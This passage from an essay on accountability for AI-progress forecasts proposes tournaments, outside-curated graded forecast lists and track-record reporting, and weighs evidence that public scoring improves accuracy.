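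Tournaments can also publish group scores without naming individuals. This anonymity is sensible for a student or a junior researcher, but it would be odd for a chief executive who used the same forecast to raise money.

### Choosing measures for researchers, companies and commentators

Researchers are best suited to tournaments. They can state probabilities, they usually want to know whether they were right, and a few dozen questions a year would give them a useful record. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, and the AI Digest have taken steps towards this. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites anyone to register forecasts in advance, after the project found the 2025 exercise useful. Researchers with detailed models also need outside critics, and a small bet can clarify what two researchers disagree about.

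Companies bear the most responsibility, so they need stricter measures. A company that publishes forecasts with dates could also publish a yearly list of its past forecasts, graded for accuracy. Outsiders should choose which forecasts go on the list so that the company can't leave out the embarrassing ones. The company should state its doubts beside each date. Outside reviewers can also check claims that readers can't check themselves, as METR has done with Anthropic's risk ratings.

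Commentators can, with little effort, report the track record of anyone whose forecast they repeat and review their own old columns once a year. An editor could require both without any new institution.

There is little evidence that any of these methods improves forecasters' behaviour. The Good Judgment Project found that training in probability, working in teams and "tracking" all improved accuracy. LabDerIA treats tracking as accountability, but in the project it meant putting the best performers together in elite teams, so its success doesn't show that keeping score makes people forecast better. The participants were also volunteers who enjoyed forecasting and had no products to sell.

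Benaich's team has graded its own forecasts in public for eight years without any clear improvement in accuracy. Counting partials as half, it scored 58% on its forecasts from 2018 to 2021 and 56% on those from 2022 to 2025. The later forecasts may have been harder, but nobody can tell because the team didn't give probabilities. Public grading has made the team's record easier to check, which is valuable even if it hasn't made the forecasts more accurate.

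Organisers of a yearly survey could test, with little extra work, the effect of publishing forecasters' scores by name. They could tell a random half of the respondents that their scores will appear under their names, then compare the accuracy of the two halves and the number in each who decline to answer.
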